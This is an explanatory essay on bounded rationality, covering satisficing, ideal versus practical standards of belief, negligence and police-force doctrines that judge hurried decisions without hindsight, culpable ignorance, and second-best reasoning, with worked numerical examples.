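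Someone who chooses a room by satisficing, or taking the first one that is good enough, may have used the right method even if she ends up with a much worse room than she could have found. Suppose comparing every room takes two hours, satisficing takes ten minutes, and her time is worth $20 an hour. A full comparison would then use about $37 more of her time. If it would find a room worth only $20 more to her on average, she should satisfice.

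In 1921 the economist Frank Knight concluded that it is rational to be irrational when the effort of thinking outweighs its benefits. Philosophers and economists have looked for ways to avoid this apparent contradiction.

### Judging the choice by the method

Herbert Simon judged a choice by how the person reached it. He wrote in 1976 that behaviour is "procedurally rational when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". On his view, if satisficing was a sensible way to choose a hotel, booking the room was rational. According to Thorstad, most theorists of bounded rationality agree with Simon.

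Thorstad objects that this excuses plain mistakes. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

People who face the bat-and-ball problem usually sense that they might be wrong, since they answer more slowly and less confidently than when it contains no trap. But it may be reasonable not to check. Checking every quick answer would waste a lot of time, and checking only some means missing a few mistakes. If an answer is rational whenever it results from a reasonable decision about how hard to think, then "10 cents" is a rational answer. Thorstad thinks it is more accurate to say that the person sensibly decided not to check, then reasoned badly and reached a bad answer.

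A defender of Simon could say that whether an answer is rational depends only on the reasoning that directly produced it. The reasoning about the ball was bad, so the answer is irrational, even if it was sensible not to check. But then we can judge reasoning on its own merits, whatever led the person to use it, and it is unclear why we can't judge the hotel booking the same way.

### Accepting what is good enough

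The philosopher Michael Slote proposed in 1984 that an act is right if it is good enough, even if it isn't the best. On this view, the shopper was right to book the hotel room because it was acceptable, and someone buying vinegar doesn't have to spend half an hour finding the best bottle.

Slote's view goes further than using satisficing to guide a search, because it permits choosing a worse option even when finding the better one takes no effort. He imagines a woman selling her house who could get a higher price without delay or added risk. She asks for less because the lower price is good enough for her, and Slote thinks she does nothing wrong.

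Thorstad suspects that the seller seems reasonable only because we find it hard to believe that the higher price has no drawbacks. If it has none, she is turning down extra money that she could at least give to charity. Likewise, if Slote's view counted an expected score of 80 as good enough, it would allow a doctor to withhold the drug from a patient with a 0.4 probability of infection. Withholding it has an expected score of 84, but the doctor would know that giving it has an expected score of 90 and takes no more thought.

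Slote's view also fits badly with how people react to their own mistakes. Someone who learns that she booked the wrong room or borrowed too much may defend the way she decided, but she doesn't usually insist that the choice itself needs no correction.

### Judging the choice and the method separately

Thorstad's own solution is to judge the choice and the method separately, by the same demanding standard. The shopper's booking was irrational because another room had higher expected utility. Satisficing was rational if no other way of deciding had higher expected utility, counting the time and effort each would take.

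Similarly, the doctor's hospital checklist is a better method than spending an hour on the patient's chart, but it will sometimes lead her to withhold the drug from a patient whose chart supports a 0.7 probability of infection. On Thorstad's view, she will then have chosen the right method but the wrong treatment.

This leaves open whether she deserves blame, and Thorstad's answer is less convincing. He describes a mother who is so busy with work, feeding her children and keeping the lights on that she has little attention left for the long-term effects of a loan. She borrows too much, can't repay it, and the family loses its home. Thorstad says she used her attention rationally. But he also says her family can blame her for the loan, and concludes from this that taking it was irrational.

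It seems harsh to blame her if she could have avoided the loan only by neglecting something more urgent. We can call the loan a mistake without blaming her, just as Graham's objectivist says you act wrongly but blamelessly when you leave a cloakroom with someone else's identical jacket. Thorstad's later summary on The Brains Blog, *Inquiry under bounds*, is closer to this view. He blames attitudes rather than agents there, because people often could have avoided an irrational attitude only by inquiring irrationally.

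The difference matters when other people decide how to treat her. Suppose a government helps only people who lost their homes through no irrational choice of their own. It will house her if it looks at how she divided her attention, but not if it looks at the loan. Thorstad thinks how people decide usually deserves at least as much emphasis as what they choose.

Z Quanbeck raises a different problem in Syndicate's discussion of Thorstad's book on inquiry. Thorstad wants to show that much apparently biased thinking is rational, but Quanbeck argues that Thorstad's demanding standard makes this difficult. For example, the shopper could have allowed an extra mile for every $20 she saved. This might have taken no longer and found her the better room. In that case, her satisficing wasn't the best method and so wasn't rational. Thorstad allows that rationality could come in degrees, so he could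 say that her method was nearly as good as the best one.

### What makes an act right and how to decide

Moral philosophers had already made a similar distinction between judging acts and judging ways of deciding. The simplest form of utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one with the best results for everyone, which seems to require endless calculation. In 1971 Eugene Bales answered that a theory of what makes acts right doesn't have to be a procedure for choosing them. Utilitarianism could be true even if people do more good by following rules of thumb than by calculating.

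R. M. Hare developed the idea in *Moral Thinking* (1981). He imagined an archangel with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, who could work out the best act every time. Human beings do better if they train themselves in simple principles, such as keeping promises, and examine those principles when they have time to think.

Peter Railton argued in 1984 that a good person may sometimes do the wrong thing because of the traits that make him good. In his example, Juan spends money on a trip to see his wife in another city, although the money would do more good if he gave it to famine relief. The trip may be wrong by utilitarian standards, but Juan may still have the best character for doing good over a lifetime, because if he were less devoted to his wife, he might also care less about other people.

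One bad result is a poor reason to change a good rule. Suppose a doctor follows a hospital's checklist and withholds a drug from a patient who turns out to be infected. If the hospital then dropped the checklist and made doctors spend an hour on each chart instead, its patients would do slightly worse on average. But a good rule doesn't excuse a doctor who follows it and gives a drug knowing that the patient is allergic to it.

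### How courts judge emergencies

In negligence cases, courts judge whether someone took reasonable care, and the sudden emergency doctrine lets them allow for how little time the person had. In *Cordas v. Peerless Transportation* (1941), an armed robber got into a New York taxi. The driver braked suddenly and jumped out, and the taxi rolled onto the pavement and injured a mother and her two children. The court held that he had not been negligent, because the law doesn't require someone with a gun at his back to choose as carefully as someone in no danger.

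The English case *Jones v. Boyce* (1816) shows why hurried decisions should be judged without hindsight. A rein broke on a coach, and a passenger who feared that it would overturn jumped off and broke his leg. The coach stayed upright, so he would have been safer in his seat. He still won damages from the coach owner, whose faulty equipment had put him in danger, because jumping had been reasonable at the time.

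American courts generally don't make allowances for an emergency when the person's own carelessness caused it. Some, including those in Mississippi and Alaska, have abolished or discouraged separate jury instructions about emergencies. Reasonable care already means care that is reasonable in the circumstances, and a separate instruction might make jurors think the law excuses more than it does.

The US Supreme Court applied a similar standard to the police in *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic who needed sugar, hurried into a shop and quickly left because the queue was too long. An officer named Connor found this suspicious and stopped the car he was in. Other officers arrived, handcuffed Graham and injured him, although he and his friend tried to explain that he was ill. Connor then learned that nothing had happened in the shop.

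Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that force must be "objectively reasonable". Courts must judge it from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer at the scene, without "the 20/20 vision of hindsight", and allow for the split-second judgments officers often have to make. The Court did not decide whether the officers had acted reasonably, and sent the case back for a lower court to reconsider.

The rule against hindsight can help either side. According to FLETC's *Part II*, a training guide for US federal officers, the report that nothing had happened at the shop couldn't count against Connor, but if he had learned the next day that Graham had a violent record, that couldn't have counted in his favour. ABA Journal's *Doctrine protecting officers for split-second decisions is blamed for more police killings* reports that many criminologists hold the rule partly responsible for the large number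 of people killed by American police.

Some lower courts went further and ignored everything that happened before the moment of danger. In 2016 Roberto Felix, a deputy near Houston, stopped Ashtian Barnes over suspected unpaid tolls. When Barnes's car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and fired two shots, killing Barnes. According to Lexipol's *U.S. Supreme Court Rejects 5th Circuit’s ‘Moment-of-Threat’ Rule* (2025), the appeals court considered only the two seconds Felix spent on the doorsill. It ruled for Felix because he could reasonably have thought his life was in danger during that time.

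In May 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this approach in *Barnes v. Felix*. Justice Elena Kagan (2025) wrote that courts must consider all the circumstances, and that this inquiry "has no time limit", as SCOTUSblog reports. Earlier events may show that a suspect's ambiguous movement was more or less threatening than it looked. Felix may have created the danger himself by jumping onto the car, but Kagan did not decide whether that counts against an officer, because the lower courts had not addressed the question.

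Courts ignore hindsight because an officer can't use information that arrives after he fires. That reason doesn't justify looking only at the last two seconds before the shot, because he does know what he did a moment earlier. Under that limit, an officer could make a series of reckless choices that left him with no safe option and be judged only on the final one.

### Ignorance that is your own fault

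People can also create their own ignorance. In her 1983 article "Culpable Ignorance", the philosopher Holly Smith discussed a doctor who damages a premature baby's eyes by giving it too much oxygen. He doesn't know the treatment is dangerous, but would have known if he had read a recent issue of his medical journal. Smith asked whether he is to blame only for failing to read it, or also for harming the baby.

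One reason to blame the doctor only for not reading the journal is that he meant well when he treated the baby. Another is that a colleague who neglected the same journal for equally bad reasons, but never had to treat such a baby, seems to have been just as careless. But it would be strange to tell the baby's parents that he did nothing blameworthy in giving the oxygen, since it did harm that he could and should have known how to avoid.

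The doctor with the possibly infected patient could face a similar complaint. Suppose she should have ordered the imperfect test when he arrived, but forgot, and now has to decide without the result. Her credence is 0.4, so she should still give the drug. But forgetting the test lowered her expected score from 93.6 to 90, so it was a mistake however the patient turns out.

When doctors forget the test, 48 of every 100 such patients get side effects they could have avoided, but the 4 infected patients the test would have missed are better off, and it makes no difference to the rest. A reviewer who looked only at results would blame some doctors for this mistake, overlook it in others, and praise a few.

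A reviewer also has to decide how far back to look. If the doctor forgot the test because she was resuscitating another patient, she had good reason to attend to that patient first and her later ignorance is not her fault, but it may be if she was chatting with a friend. Jill could have learned which drug was the cure by calling a former colleague, but she had no reason to think of it, so she is not at fault either. An earlier failure to find something out makes a person's ignorance culpable only if the failure was unreasonable given what she knew at the time, and reviewers are as prone to hindsight about that as about the final decision.

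## If no one can meet the ideal standard, what is it for?

A reviewer can fairly criticize a doctor for forgetting to order a test, but nobody would criticize her for being unsure of a theorem that no one has yet proved, even though full coherence requires her to be certain of it. No human meets that standard, so philosophers who study it have to explain why anyone else should care. Their ideal usually removes limits on thinking, such as those of memory and computing power, but gives the thinker no extra information.

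### Three challenges to the ideal

Jennifer Carr's *Why Ideal Epistemology?* defends the ideal standard against three challenges. The first is that it changes the subject. Many people count as rational in ordinary speech, but nobody does by the ideal standard, so its defenders seem to be using the word in a different sense. The second is that it breaks the principle that "ought" implies "can", because it requires thinking that no human can do. The third is that it is pointless, because if everyone fails, the standard doesn't separate a careful judge of evidence from a conspiracy theorist.

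### One ranking, different limits

Carr's answer starts from how people use the word "ought". Suppose Kerry's library books are due at 6 p.m. She ought to return them by then. At 5:40, when she is an hour away, we can also truly say that she ought to return them tomorrow and pay the fine. The two statements don't contradict each other, because when we make the second, we assume she will miss the deadline. The library's ranking of outcomes is the same in both cases. Returning the books on time is best, returning them late and paying is next best, and doing neither is worse. Only the set of outcomes we treat as still open has changed.

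Carr thinks judgments about belief work the same way. You ought never to forget your evidence, but if you have forgotten some, your credences ought to fit what you remember. Ideally, the doctor who was called away after reading one of two sets of blood results ought to have the credence in infection that the whole chart supports, whether that is 0.1 or 0.5. But given that she has read only one set, her credence ought to be 0.3.

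If Carr is right, ideal and practical judgments are about the same subject, because they use one ranking of belief states and differ only in which limits they hold fixed.

Her reply about "can" is similar. Someone whose skeleton allows it can grasp her ankles from a standing backbend, in the sense that she could do it after a few years of stretching. In another sense she can't, because she would fall over if she tried now. Unlike an ideal "ought", a practical "ought" implies that a person can comply given at least some of her mental limits. But even a practical "ought" doesn't excuse everything people can't help. Some patients are convinced that one of their limbs belongs to someone else, and no proof changes their minds, but we still call the belief irrational.

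The library example only partly answers the objection that the ideal is pointless. It shows that a set of rules can guide people who have already broken the first one, but perhaps they need only the rules for latecomers. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar objection to ideal theories of justice. He argued that a hiker can tell which of two mountains is higher without knowing which is the highest in the world.

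### Are practical standards only conventions?

Carr replies that the ideal is special because it is the only standard in the ranking that doesn't depend on convention or shifting context. People learn a great deal from one another, which is easier if they reason in similar ways. Nobody can use every good rule of reasoning, and many small sets of rules would serve equally well, so a community has to settle on one. Its choice is partly arbitrary, like choosing which side of the road to drive on.

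Her main example comes from the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci. A man infers Lagrange's theorem, that every whole number is the sum of four squares (7 is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1), directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. His inference is valid, so it can never lead from truth to falsehood, but most people would call his belief a lucky guess. An ideal reasoner would be certain of the theorem at once. Practical standards can therefore forbid reasoning that the ideal allows, and Carr thinks convention explains why.

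Context affects which limits we hold fixed. We excuse people for thinking slowly or having limited memories, but not for wishful thinking or overrating their own driving. Carr finds no principled way to draw this line, since both kinds of limit are widespread and people can reduce both with effort.

Thorstad denies that practical standards have to be conventional. That idea comes from Dogramaci's theory, in which calling people rational or irrational helps a community to coordinate. Someone who rejects the theory can instead hold that people should use whichever available way of thinking leads to the most accurate beliefs or the best results. A person who can easily think harder may then have to do so, even if her neighbours don't.

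Thorstad's answer about context relies on cognitive architecture, the features of a mind that stay constant over time and across tasks. For example, working memory, which holds what you are thinking about now, has a fixed capacity, but its contents change from moment to moment. He proposes holding a person's architecture fixed and nothing else about how her mind works. Slow processing is then an excuse, but a bad heuristic isn't, because the same mind could have used a better one. He admits that the line may not be perfectly sharp. But people also disagree about when ignorance becomes culpable, and they don't conclude that the distinction between culpable and innocent ignorance is arbitrary.

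This answer works well for most of the limits Carr lists, but it has trouble with built-in faults. In *Non-Ideal Epistemic Rationality*, Hughes imagines someone whose brain is wired to overweight evidence for what he already believes about certain topics. The fault seems to be part of his architecture, so Thorstad's proposal seems to excuse it, but his beliefs about those topics still look irrational.

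### Believing only what you can reliably get right

Hughes suggests a different practical standard, on which it is rational to form a belief about a question if you can do so in a way that reliably gets the answer right. Otherwise you should suspend judgment. Suppose that, on your evidence, the probability of rain in Paris next Wednesday is exactly 0.67745. A perfect reasoner should believe that figure, but if you can't work it out, you should believe only that the probability is between, say, 0.5 and 0.8.

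On Hughes's view, you needn't believe what you can't reliably work out, but you aren't entitled to an unreliable belief just because you can't help having it. Hughes therefore accepts one version of "ought implies can" and rejects another. It follows that it is a mistake to sort limits into those that excuse and those that don't. Limited computing power is supposed to be a good excuse, but someone who can't do a calculation and guesses an exact figure is irrational. Someone who declines to have an opinion on a question because he knows he is biased about it is rational, even though bias is supposed to be a bad excuse.

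He also explains the leap to Lagrange's theorem without mentioning convention. An ordinary person who made the leap would be guessing, and guessing is unreliable even when the guess is right. Someone who could see that the theorem follows would be rational to believe it, whatever other people thought, just as someone with extraordinary eyesight could rationally believe there is a rabbit two miles away.

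I find no need for convention after this explanation, but context is harder to remove.

A passenger asks a taxi driver on a busy roundabout what 9 × 12 is. The driver could work it out in seconds, but it is fine for him to have no opinion until he is through the traffic, so "can" has to mean something like "can while still concentrating on the road". But wanting a friend to be innocent is no excuse for ignoring overwhelming evidence of his guilt. Hughes admits he doesn't know what separates good excuses from bad ones. His account also covers belief but not credence or action, so it gives no guidance on when the doctor should treat a patient who probably isn't infected.

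### One kind of rationality or two?

Thorstad's two readings of bounded rationality describe the doctor's credence of 0.3 differently. The weak reading allows two compatible kinds of assessment, so her credence is rational for someone who has read half the results, but it also falls short of the ideal. The strong reading allows only one kind, so 0.3 is just the rational credence for her. The doctor should do the same thing on either reading. Thorstad prefers the strong reading, but he doesn't argue that ideal theory is useless. Carr's single ranking fits the weak reading better, since on her view the ideal "ought" still applies to people who can't comply with it.

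Marc-Kevin Daoust's reply to Carr, *Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals*, challenges her claim that we should look to ideal theory for robust norms. Daoust argues that we must confirm that the main results of idealized theory also hold in other conditions, and that we need the frameworks of non-ideal theory to capture the fundamental nature of norms of belief. The demand for confirmation is reasonable. For example, free information can't lower the expected utility of someone who is certain to respond to it correctly, but it can lower that of a doctor who fears she will read a test result backwards.

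### Is it better to be closer to the ideal?

Some goals are worth approaching even if you never reach them. Learning part of a language is useful, for example, while the second-best candidate for a job gets nothing. Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019), which Liz Jackson reviews in *Settling the Unsettled*, argues that coherence is worth approaching, because people whose credences are less incoherent represent the world more accurately and act on better guidance, even if they never become fully coherent.

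Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* illustrates the argument with Joshua, who has credence 0.2 that a coin will land heads and also 0.2 that it will land tails. He therefore thinks 20 cents is a fair price for a bet that pays $1 on heads, and the same for tails. If he sells both bets, he collects 40 cents and has to pay out $1, so he is certain to lose 60 cents. If he raises both credences to 0.35, his certain loss falls to 30 cents, and at 0.5 it disappears.

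His credences also become more accurate, however the coin lands. A common measure of inaccuracy is the sum of the squared gaps between each credence and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). Joshua's total falls from 0.68 to 0.545 and then to 0.5. Staffel shows that incoherent people can always move toward coherence in some way that reduces both their inaccuracy and their exposure to sure losses.

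Now suppose Joshua knows that the coin lands heads only 20% of the time. His credence in heads was right, and only his credence in tails was wrong. Someone offers him a choice between a cautious bet, which pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and a bold bet, which loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. On average the bold bet pays 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 6 = 4.6 and the cautious one pays 3.8.

| Credence in heads and in tails | Certain loss on the pair of $1 bets | Average inaccuracy | Average payoff of the bet he chooses |
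|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 60 cents | 0.68 | 4.6 if he relies on his credence in heads, 3.8 if he relies on tails |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| 0.2 and 0.794 | 0.6 cents | 0.32 | 4.6 |

Joshua protects himself from sure losses by moving to the nearest coherent credences, but he loses his one good reason for choosing the bold bet. The credences in the bottom row are slightly incoherent, but they serve him at least as well as 0.5 and 0.5 in every choice between two options that depends on this coin. Konek concludes that a person's exposure to sure losses is a poor measure of how well her credences guide her.

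As a repair, Konek measures guidance by how far a person's choices fall short of the best ones, averaged over the decisions she might face. He shows that an incoherent person can still move toward coherence in a way that improves both guidance and accuracy, if the two measures are similar enough. He leaves open whether they are, and his proof covers only credences in one claim and its opposite. The coin case shows that the shortest route to coherence can be a bad one, but it doesn't refute Staffel, who allows that what a person should do depends on her evidence.

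Being closer to the ideal doesn't always make someone more reasonable either. Suppose a logic student sees a theorem for the first time and, on a hunch, becomes certain that it is true. Another student gives it a credence of 0.5. The first student's certainty matches the ideal, but many people would call the second student the rational one. Staffel suggests that the evidence supports certainty, but that the first student didn't reach it rationally. She presents her theory as a way to evaluate people, not advise them, which Jackson finds disappointing in a theory meant for people who fall short of the ideal.

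### When copying part of the ideal does harm

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that if one condition for the best possible outcome can't be met, it may be a mistake to meet the others. This is called the theory of the second best. In *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, Daoust (2024) explains how it applies to belief.

Copying features of an ideal can be foolish. Suppose that at your ideal party a hundred guests eat a hundred pieces of cake, but nobody is coming. It would be a mistake to make a hundred pieces anyway. It seems more sensible to preserve the ideal relationship of one piece per guest and make none. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that even copying an ideal's relationships can fail.

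Daoust's example has three kinds of fruit. With a apples, b bananas and c cherries, your welfare is

ab + bc + ca,

and your choices must satisfy the constraint

a + b²c² + (b² + c²)/4 = 1.

At the best mix, the last bit of each fruit adds welfare in proportion to how much of the constraint it uses. This gives two ideal ratios, one comparing apples with cherries and the other bananas with cherries. In this example, the banana ratio holds only if you have equal amounts of bananas and cherries. Suppose you can't achieve the apple ratio, perhaps because a tax has doubled the price of apples.

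| | Apples | Bananas | Cherries | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ideal ratios hold | 0.577 | 0.668 | 0.668 | 1.218 |
| Apple ratio out of reach, banana ratio kept | 0.300 | 0.790 | 0.790 | 1.097 |
| Apple ratio out of reach, banana ratio broken | 0.328 | 0.626 | 0.946 | 1.108 |

The best attainable welfare is 1.108, which requires breaking the other ideal ratio too. That is only about 1% better than keeping the ratio, but the example shows that "follow as many of the ideal rules as you can" is not a safe principle.

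The problem can arise when the parts of an ideal affect one another. For example, a car and petrol are useful only together, one car can replace another, and driving and drinking may each make you happy but are dangerous in combination. The problem doesn't arise if you can improve each part without considering the others.

Something similar can happen to the doctor if her laboratory adds 0.1 to every probability of infection to be on the safe side, and she can't stop it. Applying the ideal threshold of 0.25 to the reported figures would then be a mistake, and she should give the drug only when the reported probability is above 0.35.

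Daoust finds the theory of second best harder to apply to credences than some philosophers assume. Rules such as coherence are usually all or nothing, whereas Lipsey and Lancaster's mathematics applies only to quantities that vary by degrees. Daoust gets such quantities from Staffel's measure of distance from coherence, and uses them to construct a case in which someone who can't satisfy one ideal ratio between her credences gets closest to rationality by departing from another. He chose the constraints for illustration, so the case shows only that the problem can occur. He thinks it may also affect scientific communities, where varied methods, trust in colleagues' reports and mutual criticism each work better or worse depending on the others.

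### Better rules can be less consistent

In *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*, Thorstad argues that people with limited time often have to choose between ways of thinking that keep them coherent and ways that give better answers. In one of his examples, someone is buying a car and has three options that differ only in price and safety.

| | Price | Safety rating |
|---|---|---|
| Car A | $19,000 | 4 stars |
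| Car B | $18,600 | 2.5 stars |
| Car C | $17,800 | 1 star |

A buyer who always takes the cheapest car is consistent, but she would choose a car with a one-star safety rating over a four-star one to save a few dollars. A more sensible buyer ignores price differences under $1,000 and compares safety instead. Comparing two cars at a time, she prefers A to B, because A is safer and costs only $400 more, and B to C, because B is safer and costs only $800 more. But she also prefers C to A, because C is $1,200 cheaper. Her preferences go in a circle, which violates one of the conditions of expected utility theory.

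She could avoid the circle by putting a price on safety. If a star is worth $500 to her, she can subtract $500 per star from each car's price, and A comes out best at $17,000. This method is coherent and takes both price and safety into account, but she has to decide what a star is worth and do a calculation for every car, which takes more work as she compares more features. Coherence and good choices therefore conflict with saving effort, and someone with enough time could have both.

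Inconsistency can also come from using different methods at different times. Suppose you choose a breakfast cereal carefully once and then keep buying it by habit, reconsidering only now and then. Over the months the box shrinks and the price rises. When you next reconsider, you switch brands, although nothing has changed since you bought the old one last week. Your choices are inconsistent, but you do better than someone who compares only quality every time and never switches. Thorstad doesn't measure how common such cases are, so they make a conflict between consistency and choosing well plausible without showing how large it usually is.

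This seems to contradict Staffel's result that moving toward coherence can always make credences more accurate. Thorstad explains that the result compares finished sets of credences, while the conflict is between the methods that produce them. Once you have an incoherent set of credences, a nearby coherent set would be more accurate. But a method that always produced coherent credences might have given you worse ones to begin with. This is another case where it helps to judge a method separately from its results.

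### Which uses of the ideal survive?

The ideal is most useful for measuring how much people lose through their limits. In the earlier example, a doctor using a hospital checklist had an expected score of 91.8. A perfect reasoner with the same chart would score 93, and someone who also knew whether the patient was infected would score 96. Reading the chart better could therefore add at most 1.2 points, while information that isn't in the chart could add up to 3 more. That is a good reason for the hospital to look for a better test before spending another year on the checklist.

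It also answers Sen's hiker example. The hospital can compare two checklists without knowing the ideal score, but it needs that score to judge whether a third is worth looking for. Even comparing the two requires a scale. Thorstad distinguishes an ideal that describes a perfect state from one that is a standard for ranking the options a person has, such as "form the most accurate beliefs you can". A practical theory needs such a standard, but it doesn't need to describe a perfect state. Under bounded optimality, for example, the best program is the one with the highest expected utility on a given machine.

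The ideal is less reliable as a guide to improvement. Joshua gained by moving toward the credences his evidence supported, but not by moving toward the nearest coherent ones. Someone who can fix only one fault should ask what fixing it will do while her other faults remain. If the laboratory's figures are too high, the doctor should correct for that before she adopts the ideal threshold.

The ideal works as a rule to follow only where following it takes almost no effort. For example, nobody needs extra time to avoid being more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. But if John Watson tried to become certain of the answer to Moriarty's logic problem by working it out, the bomb would go off before he finished.
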